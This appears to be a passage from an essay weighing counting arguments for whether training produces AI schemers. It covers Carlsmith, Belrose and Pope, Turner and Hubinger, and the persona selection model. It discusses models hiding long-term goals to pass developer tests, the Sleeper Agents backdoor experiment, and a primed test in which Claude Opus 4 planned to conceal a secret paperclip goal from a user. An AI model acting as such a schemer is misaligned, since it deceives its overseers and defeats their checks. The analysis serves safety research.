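Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we treat every restaurant as equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91%. If we treat every cuisine as equally likely, it is 33%. Bob may prefer Mexican food, so the number of restaurants doesn't determine where he ate, but it doesn't seem irrelevant. Many goals lead to scheming, whereas a model that behaves well because it wants its developers to get a raise needs one peculiar goal, so Carlsmith sees no reason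 to give that explanation much weight.

The hazy counting argument requires only that we don't know which outcome training will produce. Similarly, Bob might eat at the same restaurant every Saturday without our knowing which one. Agreement between training runs is therefore no objection to the argument, but knowledge of what training favours would be.

Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for somewhat-better-than-human models with coherent goals, trained by standard methods on long and varied tasks. That estimate reflects many other considerations, including several reasons to expect training to work against schemers.

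### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to overfitting, where we know the answer. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but a network that overfits can do almost anything on that data. Functions that overfit therefore vastly outnumber functions that generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

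Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits, and a function picked at random from these would get only about one in 20,000 new sums right. But real networks learn to add pairs of numbers they weren't trained on.

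Networks can still represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on test data (guessing would give 50%), while ordinarily trained networks scored 98.5% on test data. The good and bad networks also had similar weights, so ordinary training found a good solution even though many bad ones were nearby.

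This seems to refute the claim that training picks at random from the functions that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope think it also refutes the hazy counting argument, since someone could equally have argued that models will overfit because there are many ways to overfit.

In a comment on their essay, Carlsmith accepts that hazy counting would have given overfitting a substantial probability, but he thinks that was reasonable before anyone had the evidence. Suppose Bob's city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he played golf last week. We would have been wrong to expect him to see a film, but learning this would tell us little about where he ate.

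The overfitting result counts against scheming only if training favours some property that non-schemers have and schemers lack, and Carlsmith asks what that property is. Behaving consistently on training and test data doesn't obviously qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity might explain why networks generalise, but some researchers think it favours schemers.

Carlsmith is right that training can favour solutions that generalise without favouring honest goals. But counting gave a badly wrong answer about overfitting, where we could check it, and that should still lower our confidence in it. Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. An estimate that low needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it.

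### Indifference between goals

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

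- 1/3 if we choose two random points on the circle and join them
- 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it
- 1/4 if we choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something, so the question has no answer until we know how the chord was drawn. Counting goals raises the same problem. Carlsmith sorts models that earn high reward into four classes: those that want what the developers reward, those that want something closely correlated with it, those that want reward itself, and schemers. If each class gets equal weight, the probability of a schemer is 25%, but if each goal gets equal weight, Carlsmith's made-up ratio makes a schemer almost certain.

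One possible defence of counting arguments is to apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains the rest of a model's behaviour. If a separate "goal slot" drove that behaviour, we could spread our credence evenly over the goals that might fill it. Belrose and Pope reply that networks probably have no such slot. They expect a network to learn many habits that different situations trigger, and they regard talk of its goals as a summary of those habits. Carlsmith answers that explicit goals help explain what people do, such as booking a flight to New York because they want to go there. If models become as strategic as people, their goals could explain their behaviour in the same way.

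Carlsmith also asks what should replace indifference. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems reasonable to think that any particular resident is probably innocent. That is a fair challenge, but the space of goals, unlike a town, has no natural unit to count. The forum post seems about right that counting gives some evidence, but should move us less the further the count is from how developers actually train models. In a comment, its author notes that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution often produces animals with legs.

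### Functions, weights and programs

Alex Turner, who also commented on Hubinger's talk, agrees that counting functions can't predict what training will produce. He argues that it would be better to estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, which can give a very different answer. Suppose every weight can take 256 values, and a neuron with ten incoming weights has no effect on the output. Those ten weights can be set in about 10²⁴ ways without changing the function. Functions that leave many neurons unused therefore correspond to far more weight settings than functions that need every neuron.

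Turner mentions some evidence that a function's share of weight space approximates the probability that training finds it. But nobody knows how to estimate this share for scheming, so he thinks existing counting arguments provide almost no evidence that models will scheme. Even a good estimate might not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from a base model and usually stays close to it.

His conclusion covers only models that developers pretrain and then lightly fine-tune on human ratings, and he still worries about systems that people deliberately build to pursue goals. His criticism is less reassuring about models trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks, which many developers now build.

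Hubinger replies in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that his own counting arguments were never about functions. He illustrates a sounder method with a computer that reads an endless series of coin flips as its program. A program that needs n bits has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, since the later bits can take any value.

This method correctly favours solutions that generalise. A general rule for addition might take a few hundred bits, while a table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,000. There are countless ways to fill in the other answers, but all the programs that start with the table have a combined probability of only about 2⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰.

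Scheming is different, according to Hubinger. Suppose an aligned goal takes a bits. A schemer needs l bits to have some long-term goal and another b bits to specify which one. Each schemer has a probability of 2⁻⁽ˡ⁺ᵇ⁾, but there are 2ᵇ of them, so their combined probability is

2ᵇ × 2⁻⁽ˡ⁺ᵇ⁾ = 2⁻ˡ

If a is 30, l is 20 and b is 15, any particular schemer is 32 times less likely than the aligned model, but schemers as a group are 1,024 times more likely. Hubinger's talk compared the simplest goal of each kind, whereas this calculation adds up the probabilities of all the scheming goals.

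Another commenter points out that the calculation allows for only one non-scheming goal, when others might follow the reward closely enough to do just as well. With 1,024 such goals of 30 bits each, scheming and non-scheming goals would be equally likely. Hubinger accepts the point and says he chose the simplest possible assumptions.

Belrose objects that the method builds in a strong preference for short programs, so it isn't indifferent, and that neural networks don't behave like randomly chosen programs. Hubinger considers the method a reasonable first approximation, since networks don't generally overfit. His method avoids the mistake about overfitting, but its conclusion depends on l being smaller than a, and nobody has measured either in a real network.

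### One hundred compatible goals

Suppose 100 goals would earn a model full reward, and 90 of them would lead it to scheme. If training is equally likely to reach each goal, it has a 90% chance of producing a schemer. Scale and pretraining might reduce the set of 100 in several ways.

If training could reach 100 goals, 90 of which lead to scheming, and scale and pretraining cut these to ten without regard to scheming, then on average nine of the ten will lead to scheming. The expected share is still 90%. There is about a one in three chance that all ten will lead to scheming, and almost no chance that none will.

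If scale and pretraining favour goals that are common in human text, they might leave ten goals that training can reach, only two of which would lead to scheming. The chance of a schemer then falls to 20%, provided that training is equally likely to reach each of the ten. If 95% of training runs ended in one of those two goals, the chance would be 95%.

Narrowing could also raise the share of scheming goals. Developers might add more varied tasks that rule out eight of the ten non-scheming goals, such as wanting something that usually but not always accompanies coins. A capable schemer would adapt to the new tasks, so all 90 scheming goals could survive, making up 90 of the remaining 92, or 98%.

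Finally, training might be able to reach only one goal, which every run would then produce. Someone who knew nothing else might still give a 90% chance that this goal leads to scheming, but the figure would describe their uncertainty about which goal it is, as with the ten developers who share one outcome. Finding the same goal in fifty runs with different seeds wouldn't change the estimate, because the runs would match whether or not the goal leads to scheming. Lowering the estimate from 90% to 20% would take evidence that is 36 times more likely if the goal is harmless than if it leads to scheming.

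A smaller set therefore weakens the counting argument only if we also know something about which goals are left. To find out, researchers have looked at how simple different solutions are, the path that training takes, and the human text that models learn from.

### Simplicity

A strong bias toward simple solutions could leave very few solutions that training can reach, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with scale. Whether this weakens counting arguments for scheming depends on what counts as simple, and Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague.

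Like Kirk, Carlsmith expects schemers to benefit little from having simpler goals, because any capable model has to represent ideas such as honesty and reward. He guesses that this benefit is smaller than the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, and that developers could increase that disadvantage, for example by putting models under more time pressure.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. This is a reason for some optimism, but useful honest behaviour can also depend on small details, since adding "not" to an instruction may reverse what a model should do.

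They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming needs. This point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they don't have to do it all in a single pass through the network.

Hubinger offers contrary evidence from *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which he and his colleagues deliberately trained deceptive models. He reports that later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Turner objects that the researchers put the behaviour there themselves, so we can learn little from its survival about deception that arises naturally. The shape networks of Scimeca and colleagues similarly kept using a rule that training from random weights never found. The fact that a large model stays deceptive likewise doesn't show that ordinary training would make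 one deceptive.

### The path that training takes

Carlsmith points out that Belrose and Pope don't address two arguments about how training proceeds. In one, a model picks up a long-term goal for unrelated reasons and starts to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, training moves a model to the nearest goal that earns the highest reward. If goals that lead to scheming are far more common than others, the nearest may well be one of them.

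In this second argument, the number of goals matters less than how close they are to the model. If 90 scheming goals and 10 others were scattered at random around the model, the nearest would lead to scheming 90% of the time. But suppose pretraining has already given the model a good grasp of what it means to do as a user asks. Fine-tuning might then need only a small change to make this the model's goal, however many scheming goals are further away. In his talk, Hubinger guesses instead that turning existing goals into long-term ones is the smaller change.

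Carlsmith also notes that a model has no reason to hide a long-term goal until it understands its training. Before then, training will push against the goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. He suggests that developers could add to this pressure before models become aware of their situation. This may be hard if pretraining has already taught the models a lot about AI training.

### Characters learned from human text

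Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe more specifically which solutions pretraining leaves. All three work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict text by and about people, fictional characters and AI systems. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of the simulated characters, which they call the Assistant. They don't claim to have originated the idea.

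The account explains some surprising results, including emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code becomes misaligned more widely. Marks and colleagues suggest that this training makes the Assistant more like the kind of person who would secretly write insecure code. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the code is no longer evidence of malice, and the wider misalignment doesn't appear. In another experiment, a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. It then answered in German when told to act as Pangolin, even though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

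Researchers have also found internal features that are active when a base model processes text about people being secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening these features makes the Assistant behave that way too. This suggests that fine-tuning reuses characters from pretraining instead of building the Assistant from scratch.

If the account is right, training doesn't choose evenly among paperclips, staples and every other possible goal. We can express the idea with Bayes' rule:

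P(character | behaviour) ∝ P(character) × P(behaviour | character)

Suppose a base model gives an honest assistant 50 times the probability of a schemer who acts like one. Good behaviour in training fits both characters equally well, so fine-tuning leaves this ratio unchanged, and the schemer has a probability of about 2%. The ratio depends on the pretraining text, rather than on the number of possible goals as in a counting argument.

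Faulty rewards could quickly reverse it. If developers accidentally reward cheating, and the honest character would cheat only 1% as often as the schemer, the odds change from 50 to 1 in favour of honesty to 2 to 1 against. (A real model would have other characters to choose from, such as a careless programmer.)

Human text also contains schemers, some of them AI systems. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning by writing that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model then said its goal was to make paperclips and planned how to hide this from the user. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that fine-tuning encouraged that goal, and think the model took it from familiar stories about AI. The researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the test isn't evidence that Claude has one. It does show that the characters the model learned from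 human text include a schemer of the kind in Carlsmith's example. Marks and colleagues recommend adding more positive examples of AI to the training data.

They are unsure how completely characters explain what a model does. The network may be like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. Or it may have its own goals and play the Assistant only because doing so is useful. In the second case, we learn little about the network's goals from evidence about the Assistant's character, and the counting argument applies to those goals as before.

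Long reinforcement learning could also move a model away from the characters it learned in pretraining, especially if the tasks reward strategies that few people in the training text use. Rao and colleagues found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial features of the data, which is some evidence against the idea that models infer a character from the meaning of their actions. The persona account is still the best reason to think that pretraining removes many scheming goals, but we can't infer from it how many remain.

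### What each side should concede

If repeated runs, including new pretraining runs, give the same result on behaviour that matters for safety, people who make counting arguments should stop claiming that training picks goals roughly at random. They would need to say which goal they expect training to favour and why. Their critics should concede that training might consistently favour a schemer, and that neither matching results across seeds nor the lack of overfitting rules this out.

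If repeated training runs turn out to produce models with different goals, the critics should concede that training's biases don't determine which goals a model gets, and that one good model is limited reassurance about the next. The number of scheming goals would then be more relevant, although training might still reach some goals much more often than others. People who rely on counting should accept that differences between runs on word order or mathematical style are weak evidence of differences in goals. Studies that repeat training runs of large models have so far mostly measured these more ordinary behaviours.

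They should also accept that if outcomes vary, developers might get a non-schemer by training several models. Developers would still have to identify it, and a schemer would be trying to pass the same tests as an honest model.
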